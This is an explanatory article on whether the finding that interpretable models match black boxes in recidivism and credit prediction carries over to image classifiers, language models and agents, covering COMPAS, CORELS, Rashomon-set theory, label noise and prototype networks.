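# Does the case for interpretable models at no cost in accuracy carry over from criminal risk prediction to advanced AI?

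## What did the criminal justice studies find?

Recidivism prediction means estimating how likely a person with an arrest or conviction is to offend again. Criminologists have built tools for it since the 1920s, at first to forecast who would succeed on parole, and courts in the United States and several other countries now consult risk scores when they decide on bail, release or supervision. In the 2010s Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, and her colleagues found that rules short enough to print on a card predicted new offences about as well as complex machine learning or a commercial tool with more than a hundred inputs. Rudin concluded that high-stakes decisions should rest on models people can read. People can't read today's strongest AI systems in that sense, so whether her conclusion applies to them depends a good deal on what the studies measured.

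### Terms and measures

The data in these studies are tabular. Each row is a person, each column is a fact, and every entry means something by itself, such as an age of 24 or three prior arrests. In raw data, a single entry, such as the brightness of one pixel, one sample of a sound recording or a fragment of a word, means little alone. A model is a rule or formula that turns entries of either kind into a prediction, and a machine-learning method chooses the model by fitting it to past cases whose outcomes are known.

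Accuracy, the share of predictions that turn out right, is misleading when the outcome is rare. In one dataset examined in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020), 11% of defendants were later arrested for a violent crime. The commercial tool was 89% accurate on this dataset, but predicting that nobody will reoffend gives the same accuracy. Researchers therefore also report the AUC, or "area under the curve". This is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen person who reoffended a risk score at least as high as that of a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Models with nearly the same accuracy can have different AUCs. When Lin and colleagues gave their own statistical model ten more facts about each defendant, on matters such as work and drug use, its accuracy hardly changed but its AUC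 rose.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) calls a model interpretable if its makers have constrained its form so that people can follow how it reaches its output. What people can follow depends on the domain. Models for tabular data are usually kept short, because people can hold only a handful of items in mind at once. A black box is a model that people cannot follow. A post-hoc explanation leaves the black box in place and adds a second model or a statement to account for its outputs. People can see the actual calculation in an interpretable model, but a second model may reach the same outputs as the black box by a different calculation. In that case it is not faithful, meaning that it does not describe what the black box actually computes.

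The price of interpretability is the performance lost by choosing the best interpretable model over the best model of any kind. Comparing an interpretable model with a mediocre black box doesn't measure this loss, even if the interpretable model performs better.

### COMPAS and the three-rule list

The commercial tool is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which dates from the 1990s and belongs to Equivant, formerly Northpointe. The article *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* describes its inputs and outputs. Defendants answer 137 questions after arrest, including whether their parents ever went to jail and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. The software returns a score from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low risk, 5 to 7 is medium and 8 to 10 is high. The formula that turns the answers into a score is a trade secret.

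Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, wanted to know whether a transparent rule could do the same job. They used records from Broward County, Florida, which the news organisation ProPublica had gathered for its analysis of racial bias in COMPAS. The records cover people who received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 and 2014. Of the 6,907 with complete data, 46% faced a new charge within two years. An algorithm named CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) produced this model:

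1. If the person is male and 18 to 20 years old, predict a new offence.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new offence.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new offence.
4. Otherwise, predict none.

The first line of the list that fits a person gives the prediction. A 22-year-old with two priors fits the second line, so the prediction is yes. A 19-year-old woman with one prior fits none of the rules, so she gets the default prediction, which is no. The list varies slightly with the portion of the data used to fit it. In some versions the second rule ends at age 22, and some versions have another rule for people aged 23 to 25.

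| | COMPAS | CORELS list |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 137 questionnaire items | age, sex, prior offences |
| Formula | secret | the lines above |
| Accuracy, Broward County | 66.0% | 66.5% |

The accuracies are averages over ten rounds. In each round, the researchers fitted the rules on nine tenths of the people and tested both tools on the remaining tenth. The results varied by nearly two percentage points between rounds, so a gap of half a point is a tie. The two tools also err in similar ways, with more false alarms for black defendants and more missed reoffenders among white defendants. Neither tool is impressive, since predicting "no new offence" for everybody would have been right 54% of the time.

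One weakness of the comparison is that Angelino and colleagues reduced COMPAS's ten-point scale to a yes or no by counting every medium or high score as a yes, which discards most of the scale's detail. Their result is about yes-or-no predictions and doesn't show which tool ranks people better.

What CORELS minimises is a sum of two terms:

error on the training data + λ × number of rules

The error is the fraction of training cases that the list gets wrong. The constant λ (lambda) is the penalty for each rule, and it can be read as the accuracy one would give up to have one rule fewer. For the Broward lists λ was 0.005, or half a percentage point. Each round had 6,217 people in its training data, so adding a rule was worthwhile only if the list then classified about 31 more people correctly.

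Finding the best list is hard because there are so many candidates. The researchers started from 13 yes-or-no facts about each person, which combined into about 122 possible conditions, and there are some 1.8 million ways to choose and order three of those. CORELS can skip most of the work because the first matching rule decides each case, so later rules can't undo the mistakes of earlier ones. The mistakes made by the opening rules, plus the penalty for their length, give a minimum score for every list that begins with them. Once that minimum is higher than the score of the best complete list so far, the algorithm can discard all of those lists without checking them. On the Broward data, it found the best list within a second and took about a minute to prove that no better one existed.

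The proof is the main advance over older methods, which add conditions one at a time and keep whatever looks best at each step. When such a method returns a poor or overly long model, nobody can tell whether a good short one existed. The proof covers only the training data and lists made from the particular conditions used, so how well the list predicts for new people still has to be tested.

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found that a simple linear formula using only two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, was nearly equivalent to COMPAS. The formula was 67% accurate, according to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018).

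### Secret is different from complicated

These findings don't establish that simple models match complex ones, because COMPAS may not be complex. Rudin uses "black box" both for functions too complicated for anyone to understand and for functions that an owner keeps secret. A model can be both, but as far as outsiders can tell, COMPAS is only secret.

*The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) draws on the company's own documentation, which describes the raw score as a weighted sum of a few subscales and two ages: the person's current age and their age at first arrest. Three subscales feed the score for general recidivism: criminal involvement, education and work, and substance abuse. On this account, they use only 26 of the questionnaire's 137 questions. Experts designed the formula by hand, without any standard machine-learning algorithm,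 and Rudin remarks that it would apparently count as interpretable if the company published it.

Secrecy causes problems even when a formula is simple. According to the documentation, the score falls with age in a straight line. Rudin and colleagues looked at the lowest scores at each age, which should belong to people with no earlier record, and found that they fell steeply until about age 33 and more slowly afterwards. They concluded that the documentation is probably wrong about age, but only the company can check.

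The tie in accuracy between CORELS and COMPAS is probably a tie between two simple models. It is a good argument against paying for a secret formula. To learn how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model, one has to compare readable models with strong machine learning models.

### Against machine learning

Angelino and colleagues compared their interpretable model with other methods on the Broward data. These included random forests, which pool the votes of many decision trees, and AdaBoost, which combines many weak models, each fitted with extra weight on the cases earlier models got wrong. No method differed significantly from the others in accuracy. The test was not demanding, though, because the other methods ran at their default settings and received ages and prior offences already grouped into bands, which gives a flexible method less detail to use.

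*Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (Zeng, Ustun and Rudin, 2015; journal version 2017) made a stronger comparison. It used 48 yes-or-no facts about each of 33,796 prisoners released in 15 US states in 1994 to predict six kinds of new arrest within three years. It compared nine methods, most with carefully tuned settings. The readable one was SLIM (Supersparse Linear Integer Model), which produces a points system that uses at most eight facts, each worth a whole number of points between −10 and 10. A person can add up the points on paper and compare the total with a threshold.

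| New arrest for | Share of prisoners | AUC of SLIM | Best AUC among the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| any offence | 59.0% | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| drug offence | 20.0% | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| general violence | 19.1% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| domestic violence | 3.5% | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| sexual violence | 3.0% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| murder or manslaughter | 0.7% | 0.62 | 0.70 |

Using an interpretable model lowers AUC by one or two hundredths in five of the six problems, and by eight hundredths for murder and manslaughter. That last loss is substantial, but only about 240 people in the data had that outcome. The best model in the last column is not always complicated. Ridge regression, a weighted sum over all 48 facts, ties for first place for "any offence" and for general violence, and the two best methods for sexual violence are both weighted sums.

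Interpretable models were not always accurate. CART and C5.0, two standard methods for growing decision trees, scored close to 0.5 on the three rarest outcomes because they almost always predicted "no arrest" for everyone. Zeng and colleagues blame this on the fact that these methods grow a tree step by step. SLIM instead searches for the best points system as a whole, and each search took four hours of computing.

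Wang, Han and colleagues (2020) reached a similar result in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning*. They used AUC throughout, and so addressed the question of ranking that the first Broward comparison had left open. They studied six types of crime, each over six months and over two years, with data from Broward County and Kentucky. Black boxes did not do significantly better than interpretable models on any of the twelve problems, and the interpretable models generally beat COMPAS. However, a model fitted in Florida tended to do worse in Kentucky than one fitted there, and vice versa.

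Rudin is an author of all three comparisons, so other researchers' findings matter. Zeng and colleagues describe a split among criminologists. In 2013, Tollenaar and van der Heijden found no real advantage of modern machine learning over traditional statistical formulas, provided that people had prepared the data well. The same year, Berk and Bleich argued that the sophisticated methods were substantially more accurate. The finding that interpretable models are about as accurate as complex ones is well supported for general recidivism, but less well supported for rare and grave crimes.

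### A second case: credit

Another test came in 2018, when the American credit-scoring company FICO held a public competition to predict who would default on credit. Rudin recalls that the instructions were to build a black box and explain it afterwards. FICO's announcement of the winners describes the task more neutrally, as building models that were both accurate and explainable.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, entered an additive model rather than a black box in a competition using FICO credit data. The model adds up a separate contribution to the risk from each part of the credit record, so a loan officer can see the effect of each part. They reported that it was as accurate as other models, and Rudin, one of the entrants, writes that interpretable models and explained black boxes performed equally well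 on the FICO data. These black boxes were complicated models, so the result bears directly on whether interpretability reduces accuracy, and by the entrants' own account it did not. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021), a later paper on the same system, records that the entry earned a recognition award. The winning team came first on a different measure, a test of how useful its explanations were to a data scientist.

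### What Rudin claimed

Rudin drew on these cases to argue, as her paper's title says, that people should stop explaining black boxes for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. Her two main reasons are that after-the-fact explanations are unreliable and that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth.

The second reason is narrower than the slogan suggests. She writes that "there is often no significant difference in performance" between complex classifiers and much simpler ones when the data are structured (tabular), have meaningful features (inputs), and have been properly prepared. She conjectures that this is because such data tend to allow many different models of nearly equal accuracy. She also writes that some application might need a complete black box, although she had not encountered such an application in her work on healthcare,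 criminal justice, energy and finance.

Rudin is more careful still about images, where deep learning has brought major gains and interpretability is much harder to define. She grants that the choice of algorithm affects performance when the data are pixels or sound. She claimed that "some forms of interpretability" can be built into an image classifier without loss of accuracy. Her evidence at the time was a design from her own group that was approximately as accurate as the networks it started from. By November 2021, in slides for a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, she had dropped the qualification and said that interpretable models for computer vision can match a black-box network's accuracy. Both claims are about classifiers, which pick one answer from a fixed list, and neither extends to a system that writes text or acts on its own.

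## Why did the simple models lose nothing?

Rudin and her colleagues have offered two explanations. The first is that by the time a criminal record reaches a model, clerks and statisticians have reduced years of events to entries such as "three prior arrests", which leave little for a complicated model to discover. The second is that whether police arrest a person again within two years depends partly on things that haven't happened yet, such as whether the person finds a job, and even a complicated model can't predict that part of the outcome.

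Recidivism data have both properties, so the studies can't show which one matters more. The difference is important for other kinds of AI, where a problem can have one property without the other.

### When does readability cost accuracy?

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, worked out when a trade-off has to arise. They found no agreed definition of interpretability, so they did without one. They supposed only that somebody can sort the candidate models into interpretable and uninterpretable ones without looking at the training data. To demand interpretability is then to choose from a smaller set of models. The chosen model's error has two parts:

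error on new cases = approximation error + estimation error

The approximation error is the error of the best model in the set. The estimation error is the extra error that comes from choosing a model with limited data, since the model that does best on the training cases is usually not the best one in the set.

Shrinking the set of models can't reduce the approximation error, because the best interpretable model was already in the larger set. It often reduces the estimation error, because a smaller set offers fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the sample. Accuracy improves if the estimation error falls by more than the approximation error rises. Suppose the best complex model is wrong about 30% of people and the best short rule about 31%. With a few thousand training cases, the complex method might end up three points above its best error rate and the short rule one point above, so the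 short rule would be wrong about 32% of people and the complex model about 33%. With millions of cases, both would come close to their best, and the complex model would be more accurate by about a point. A tie like the one in Broward County, where each round had 6,217 training cases, may therefore be partly due to the sample size.

Clean outcomes also favour complex models. In the usual mathematical guarantees, the estimation error shrinks with the square root of C/m, where C measures how flexible the set of models is and m is the number of training cases. If the best model in the set makes almost no mistakes, the error can shrink with C/m instead. When C/m is 1/100, the error is then roughly one percentage point rather than ten. So when a complex model can be nearly perfect, its flexibility adds little error, while a short rule still makes mistakes wherever it can't express the pattern.

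An accurate short rule may also exist but be too hard to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a formula with three alternatives, each a string of conditions joined by "and". People can arguably read such a formula, but under a standard assumption in computer science, no algorithm can reliably learn one in a reasonable time. An algorithm can easily learn a much longer formula that gives the same answers. Each SLIM search on the prisoner data took four hours, which is a mild case of the same difficulty.

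In these terms, good inputs keep the approximation error of short rules low. Allowing more kinds of simple model also helps reduce this error. In a 2001 paper, the statistician Leo Breiman held that accurate models generally have to be complex. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, suspects that he was thinking only of weighted sums and the trees that his own method, CART, grows step by step. A weighted sum can't represent a risk of reoffending that falls with age and then levels off. An additive model, the kind Rudin's team built for credit risk, can represent that curve and still fit on a sheet of paper.

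Breiman heard this objection at the time from Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO). Hoadley said that an additive scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights on the same test data. Breiman answered that this was an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm, at least where outcomes are noisy.

### Many good models

Breiman also gave the name "Rashomon effect" to cases where many different models fit the same data about equally well. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime. Rudin's group has built its theory on this effect.

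Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, define the Rashomon set of a class of models F as

{ f in F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ }

Here L̂(f) is the error of model f on the training data, f̂ is the model in F with the lowest training error, and θ (theta) is a margin the researcher chooses. If the lowest error is 30% and the margin is three percentage points, the set contains every model in F with an error of 33% or less. The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in F that belong to the set.

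The argument concerns a complex class of models and a simpler class inside it, such as all weighted sums and the points systems that use a few whole-number weights. According to the argument, if the complex class has a large Rashomon set, meaning that many of its models are about as accurate as the best one, that set probably contains a simple model. In that case, searching the simple class will turn up a model about as accurate as the best complex one.

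They prove the last step. Suppose that the true error of at least one simple model, meaning its error on the whole population, is within γ (gamma) of the best complex model's. Then, with probability at least 1 − ε,

training error of the best simple model ≤ true error of the best complex model + γ + √(ln(1/ε) / 2n)

where n is the number of training cases. For 6,217 cases and 99% confidence, the last term is 1.9 percentage points. A companion bound limits how far below the complex model's true error this training error can fall by luck. The authors acknowledge that nobody can check the supposition, since nobody can measure errors on the whole population.

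The weaker step is from "there are many good models" to "one of them is simple". The word "probably" leaves much of this step uncertain, and there are two kinds of support for it.

One is a calculation that treats the simple models as a random draw from the complex class, a premise they call artificial. If a fraction R of the complex class is good, the chance that none of N random draws is good is (1 − R)^N. With 100,000 simple models, having 0.0053% of the complex class be good, or about one model in 19,000, is enough to give a 99% probability that at least one simple model is good.

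Their own measurements suggest that real ratios are far smaller. On 38 public datasets, they sampled 250,000 decision trees of depth seven for each split of the data and counted a tree as good if its error was within five points of the best. The ratios they describe as large were around 10⁻³⁷ or 10⁻³⁸ percent. At 10⁻³⁷ percent, a random draw would need more than 10³⁹ simple models to be likely to include a good one. There are only about 1.8 million ways to choose and order three conditions for a Broward rule list. Yet people do find accurate short rules in such data, so short rules must lie much closer to the good models than they would by chance, and the size of the Rashomon set doesn't explain why.

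The other argument relies on geometry rather than chance. It assumes that every good complex model has a simple model within a distance δ (delta) of it, and that the errors of any two models differ by at most K times the distance between them. The simple model nearest the best complex model then has an error at most Kδ higher. A large Rashomon set therefore contains many such simple models.

*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, illustrates two ways this can fail. The simple models may all be clustered in one part of the complex class, far from the good models, or error may jump sharply between neighbouring models. If neither happens, a single good complex model with a simple model close enough to it guarantees that a good simple model exists. A larger Rashomon set only increases the number of good simple models. The argument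 therefore depends mostly on the assumption that simple models can come close to complex ones. This is plausible for a table with a few well-chosen inputs, but it would need to be checked for anything else.

The experiments are consistent with the theory. On the datasets with the largest ratios, five methods ranging from logistic regression to boosted trees had training results within about five points of one another. Semenova and colleagues propose an easy test based on this pattern, in which similar results from very different methods suggest that a simple model is worth searching for. The test is useful but coarse, because five points would be a large difference in Broward County, where only 12 points separated COMPAS from predicting "no new offence" for everybody.

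### What noise adds

None of this explains why so many datasets have many good models. Rudin's group thinks the cause is label noise, meaning chance or error in the recorded outcomes, which no model can predict.

A small example shows the mechanism. Suppose that chance flips a share r of all yes-or-no labels, and that a model has a true error of e. The model now looks wrong in two situations. Either it was right and the label flipped, which has probability (1 − e)r, or it was wrong and the label stayed as it was, which has probability e(1 − r). Adding these gives

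measured error = r + (1 − 2r)e

| True error | Measured error, r = 0.01 | Measured error, r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.0% | 30.8% |
| 8% | 8.8% | 33.2% |
| Gap between the models | 5.9 points | 2.4 points |

If the Rashomon set includes every model within three points of the best one, the weaker model belongs to it when the labels are noisy but not when they are nearly clean.

The weaker model still has the higher measured error under noise, and enough data would reveal this. But noise multiplies the gap between the models by 1 − 2r, and the number of test cases needed to tell them apart grows with the inverse square of the gap. It therefore takes about six times as many cases at r = 0.3 as at r = 0.01.

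How much this matters depends on where the noise comes from. If clerks recorded the outcomes wrongly, the weaker model still gets six more people in every hundred wrong, and the noise only makes the gap look smaller. If the outcomes themselves are partly chance, 2.4 points is the real difference in how often the two models' predictions come true, and better records would not widen it. Recidivism data contain both kinds of noise, since whether someone reoffends depends partly on chance and police never learn of many offences. The recording errors are also unlikely to be random, because police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others.

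Boner, Chen and colleagues, in *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, turned the same arithmetic into a theorem about methods that penalise complexity. CORELS, for instance, minimises error plus λ times the number of rules. If one puts the noisy error r + (1 − 2r)e into that sum, drops the constant r and divides by 1 − 2r, what remains is

true error + λ/(1 − 2r) × number of rules

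Random noise thus has the same effect as a heavier penalty. Randomly flipping 30% of the labels in clean data would in effect raise the Broward penalty from 0.005 to 0.0125, so a further rule would have to correct about 78 training cases instead of 31.

The theorem holds for any class of models with any such penalty, but only for plain misclassification error and for noise that affects every case equally. It also describes an average over all possible draws of the noise, and a small dataset contains only one draw. When noise does lead to a simpler model, that model provably has a higher error on the clean data than the one it replaces. The theorem therefore supports choosing the simpler model given the penalty, but not the stronger claim that the simpler model loses nothing.

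A separate paper tries to explain how analysts arrive at simple models in practice. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe four steps:

1. Noise makes a model's errors more variable from case to case. The variance is p(1 − p) for a measured error of p, so in the example above the better model's variance rises from 0.03 to 0.21.
2. With more variance, results on the training data become a worse guide to results on new data.
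3. The analyst notices this when testing the model on held-out cases and switches to a simpler class of models.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models is good, so it may be possible to find one that is simpler still.

The paper proves the first step for several kinds of noise, including noise that affects some groups more than others, and gives a bound for the second that grows with the variance. The third step is a human decision, which the researchers imitated by adding noise to four datasets and letting cross-validation (repeated testing on held-out cases) choose the depth of a CART tree. The chosen depth fell as the noise rose. They checked the fourth step on 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under assumptions about the quality of the inputs and of the good trees.

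When researchers added noise to 12 datasets, the number of good trees rose on average, as the theory predicts. They concede that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on such experiments. The third step in the path from noise to simpler models also has a gap. An analyst who sees a complex model overfit can switch to a short rule, but can also keep the black box and restrain it, for example by using fewer trees in a boosted model. Noise is a reason to avoid needless complexity, but it doesn't by itself make a model small enough for people to read.

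A large Rashomon set isn't necessary for an accurate simple model to exist, either. The Monks problems are artificial tables whose labels come from short logical rules. A simple model performs excellently on them, even though they have few good trees.

### Does the result still hold for tables?

The evidence is still good for the problems Rudin had in mind. Boner and colleagues list the sizes of decision trees that match the accuracy of black boxes. The trees needed five to ten leaves (the end points where a tree gives its prediction) on four recidivism datasets and four or five on four credit datasets, so anyone could read one in a minute.

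Rudin had the same experience outside criminal justice. From 2007 she worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York City, using repair tickets typed by dispatchers and cable records going back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, a standard weighted-sum method. Because the power engineers could understand the simple models, they pointed out problems in the data, which led to better accuracy. Comparing models on a fixed dataset misses this benefit.

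Her claim has become harder to defend for tables in general. Tabular foundation models are neural networks that train in advance on a huge number of artificial tables and then make predictions on a new one without further training. In *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2025), Hollmann, Müller and colleagues reported that their TabPFN v2, the best known of these models, clearly beat tuned boosted trees on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. One would expect a flexible model to suffer most from estimation error on datasets this small, but the training on artificial tables apparently supplies some of the information they lack.

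*TabArena* (2025), a benchmark by Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, also includes a readable model, the Explainable Boosting Machine, which is additive but allows some pairs of inputs to interact. It ranked below the leading boosted trees and neural networks. This doesn't overturn the recidivism result, because such rankings average over many datasets, some with noisy outcomes and some without, and a lower rank can reflect a very small loss in performance. Still, it is unsafe to assume that a readable model will match the best complex ones just because the data are tabular, and Rudin's remark that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" in noisy problems now looks too sweeping.

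In one test, complex models gained little over simple ones in predicting human outcomes, even with far richer data. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams used thousands of facts about each of more than 4,000 American families to predict six outcomes when the child was 15, including school grades and eviction. *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports that the best entries explained about a fifth of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about a twentieth for the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a regression with four inputs.

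Savcisens and colleagues got a different result in *Using Sequences of Life-Events to Predict Human Lives* (2023). They trained a network called life2vec on Danish national registers covering millions of people. The network processes a life as a sequence of dated events, such as diagnoses and job changes, much as a language model processes a sentence. It predicted which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years, and did about 11% better on the main measure than the other methods, which included logistic regression and life tables.

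Death within four years is surely a noisy outcome, so noise alone doesn't guarantee a tie between simple and complex models. The Danish data differ from the American in two ways that matter under Dziugaite and colleagues' analysis. They include far more cases, which reduces a complex model's estimation error, and much of their information lies in the order and timing of events, which a short rule over a few totals can't express. Fragile Families had rich inputs but few families, and a four-input formula did nearly as well there as anything else.

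### Pixels, words and actions

Rudin divides machine learning into noisy and non-noisy problems. Detecting a chair in a photograph is non-noisy because the label isn't random. She places computer vision and language among the non-noisy problems and says that enormously complex neural networks dominate both. Her theory therefore gives no reason to expect a simple model to match them.

This division leaves out the inputs. Meaningful inputs and noisy outcomes can occur in any combination:

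| | Inputs largely settle the outcome | Outcome is partly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Each entry has a meaning | artificial tables made from a rule | rearrest, credit default |
| Single entries mean little | whether a photograph shows a chair | cancer years after a mammogram, the next word of a text |

The bottom right cell fits the noise theory poorly. Developers first train language models to predict the next word of a text, which is a very noisy task because the preceding words seldom determine the next one. Large networks are nevertheless far better at it than any short rule. Rudin's label fits tasks such as answering a question that has one right answer, but not predicting text. Where single entries mean little, simple models are less accurate than complex ones even when the outcome is noisy.

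The explanation depends on the assumption that simple models can come close to complex ones. One result that Semenova and colleagues collected in 2019 covers models that divide the input space into N pieces and give one constant answer in each, as a decision tree does. For smooth functions of d inputs, the upper bound on the error falls in proportion to N^(−1/d), so halving the bound takes 2^d times as many pieces. With three inputs, such as age, sex and prior offences, that means eight times as many pieces. With the 784 inputs of a small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, it means about 10²³⁶ times as many.

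Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, reaches a similar conclusion about simple stand-ins for an existing model. For smooth functions, the length of the shortest stand-in within a given error grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Rao also proves that a stand-in significantly simpler than the original must differ from it on some inputs. This second result doesn't directly apply to Rudin's proposal, because an interpretable model that replaces a black box need not copy it, and the CORELS list didn't reproduce COMPAS. Such a model may disagree with the black box on many cases and still be right just as often.

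Both exponential results concern the worst case among smooth functions. Real photographs and sentences are far more regular, or no network could learn from them either. A network uses this regularity by computing new quantities from the pixels or words over many layers, but those quantities have no names. In recidivism prediction, people had done the equivalent work beforehand and named the resulting columns of data. A readable model for raw data therefore has to compute meaningful intermediate quantities itself, and the question is how much accuracy it loses by using only quantities that people understand.

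The theorems are also hard to apply to text and actions, because they are about predictions with a single right answer. Most of them assume a yes-or-no label and measure accuracy by counting mistakes. A request for a summary has many acceptable answers and no error rate of that kind. Two systems could have equal average ratings from human judges and still differ in which mistakes they make and how bad those are, so a single number can't show that they are equally accurate.

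An agent, a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, also breaks the assumption that training cases are independent draws from one fixed source, because its actions change what it sees next. A small disadvantage at each step can add up. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 50 independent steps without a mistake in about 61% of attempts, while one that is right 98% of the time does so in about 36%. The same one-point difference in accuracy would be a tie in Broward County. An agent's outcomes also often contain little noise, since a program either passes its tests or fails them, and complexity harms flexible models least when there is little noise.

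Readable systems for images, text or actions may still be as accurate as unreadable ones. Dziugaite and colleagues' analysis allows for a tie whenever the interpretable class contains a model about as good as the best, whatever the inputs are. For recidivism, the inputs, the noise and the modest samples all gave reason to expect a tie before anybody ran a comparison. Those reasons don't carry over to a frontier system, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models or an agent built on it, so somebody has to build the readable version and measure it.

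### What Rudin says about language models

In AIhub's *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), an interview from August, Rudin says simple models match complex ones in lending, criminal justice and many healthcare problems because the data are too noisy to support a complex model. She says her proofs apply when there is noise in the data.

She told AIhub that nobody has any idea how to make large language models interpretable, "because we don't know what interpretability ...", and called this an important direction for future work. This problem is more basic than a loss of accuracy. Without a definition there is no best interpretable model to compare with other models, so nobody can measure how much accuracy is lost by requiring interpretability. Developers who do build language models to be interpretable, such as Steerling-8B, have to supply their own definition, which others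 may reject.

She also accepts black boxes where mistakes matter little, as in advertising, or where a person can check and correct the output afterwards, as when a program outlines the organs in a medical scan. So her objection to black boxes in high-stakes decisions is strongest where nobody can tell at the time whether the output is right. This is the case with risk scores, because the judge has to act years before the outcome is known.

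### Three questions for any readable model

Interpretability has no general definition, so it is better to ask the same three questions about each proposed system than to ask whether it is "interpretable".

- **Is performance equal?** The standard is the best available model of any kind, and the size of any loss matters more than whether it is statistically significant.
- **How much of the computation can a person read?** A system may have a readable last step that depends on thousands of unreadable ones.
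- **Is what the person reads what the model actually computes?** If not, the description isn't faithful, however clear it is.

The CORELS list does well on all three questions. COMPAS matched its accuracy, but its formula is secret, so it fails the second question and outsiders can't check the third.

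## Can an image classifier be transparent and as accurate?

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, consists of 150,528 numbers. In principle CORELS could search for a short rule based on a few of them, such as "if the pixel in row 112, column 80 is bright, predict woodpecker". Such a rule would be easy to read but useless, because if the photographer had stood a step to the left, that pixel would have shown a leaf and the prediction would have changed, although the bird had not. Rudin accepts this and writes that sparsity makes no sense for pixels. In their survey of the field, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin, Chen and colleagues ask whether anyone would find an image classifier interpretable because it used only a few pixels.

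Rudin's alternative starts from how people explain such judgements to each other. A birdwatcher might point at a bird's head and say which species' head it resembles, or might list features such as a curved beak and a red crown. Prototype networks work in the first way, comparing parts of an image with stored parts of training images. Concept bottleneck networks work in the second, predicting named features and then using those to predict the answer.

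### Comparing parts

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, a paper from Rudin's group, introduced the best-known prototype network, ProtoPNet. They tested it mainly on CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species that most later work also uses. ProtoPNet classifies a photograph in four steps:

1. An ordinary image network turns the photograph into a feature map, a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers and corresponds roughly to one region of the picture.
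2. The program compares every cell with 2,000 prototypes, ten for each species. A prototype is a list of the same length, copied from one cell of a training photograph, so a person can look at the piece of the photograph it came from.
3. Each prototype gets a similarity score from the cell that matches it best.
4. For each species, the program computes a weighted sum of the similarity scores. The species with the highest sum is the prediction.

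The similarity score in the third step is

log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where d is the distance between the two lists of numbers and ε (epsilon) is a small constant that keeps the score finite when they are identical. With ε at 0.0001, for example, a perfect match scores 9.2, a squared distance of 0.01 scores 4.6 and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7.

In one of the paper's examples, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker matches a stored woodpecker head with a score of 6.5, and its wing matches a stored wing with a score of 4.4. When the model scores a species, that species' own prototypes start with a weight of 1, so these two matches would contribute 10.9 points. Other species' prototypes start with a weight of −0.5, and the last stage of training pushes those weights towards zero, which discourages the model from identifying a bird by its lack of resemblance to other species.

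Training first adjusts the prototypes freely, rewarding the network for placing each image near a prototype of its own species and far from those of other species. The program then replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a training photograph of the same species. Chen and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, this replacement can't change a confident correct prediction if it moves the prototypes only a small enough distance.

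The matches are therefore part of the calculation. A saliency map, which is made after the network classifies an image, highlights the regions that influenced the result but doesn't show what the network did with them.

### Accuracy then and now

Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six standard networks and compared each version with the same network without prototypes. These are the accuracies on bird photographs cropped to the bird:

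| Base network | ProtoPNet | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |

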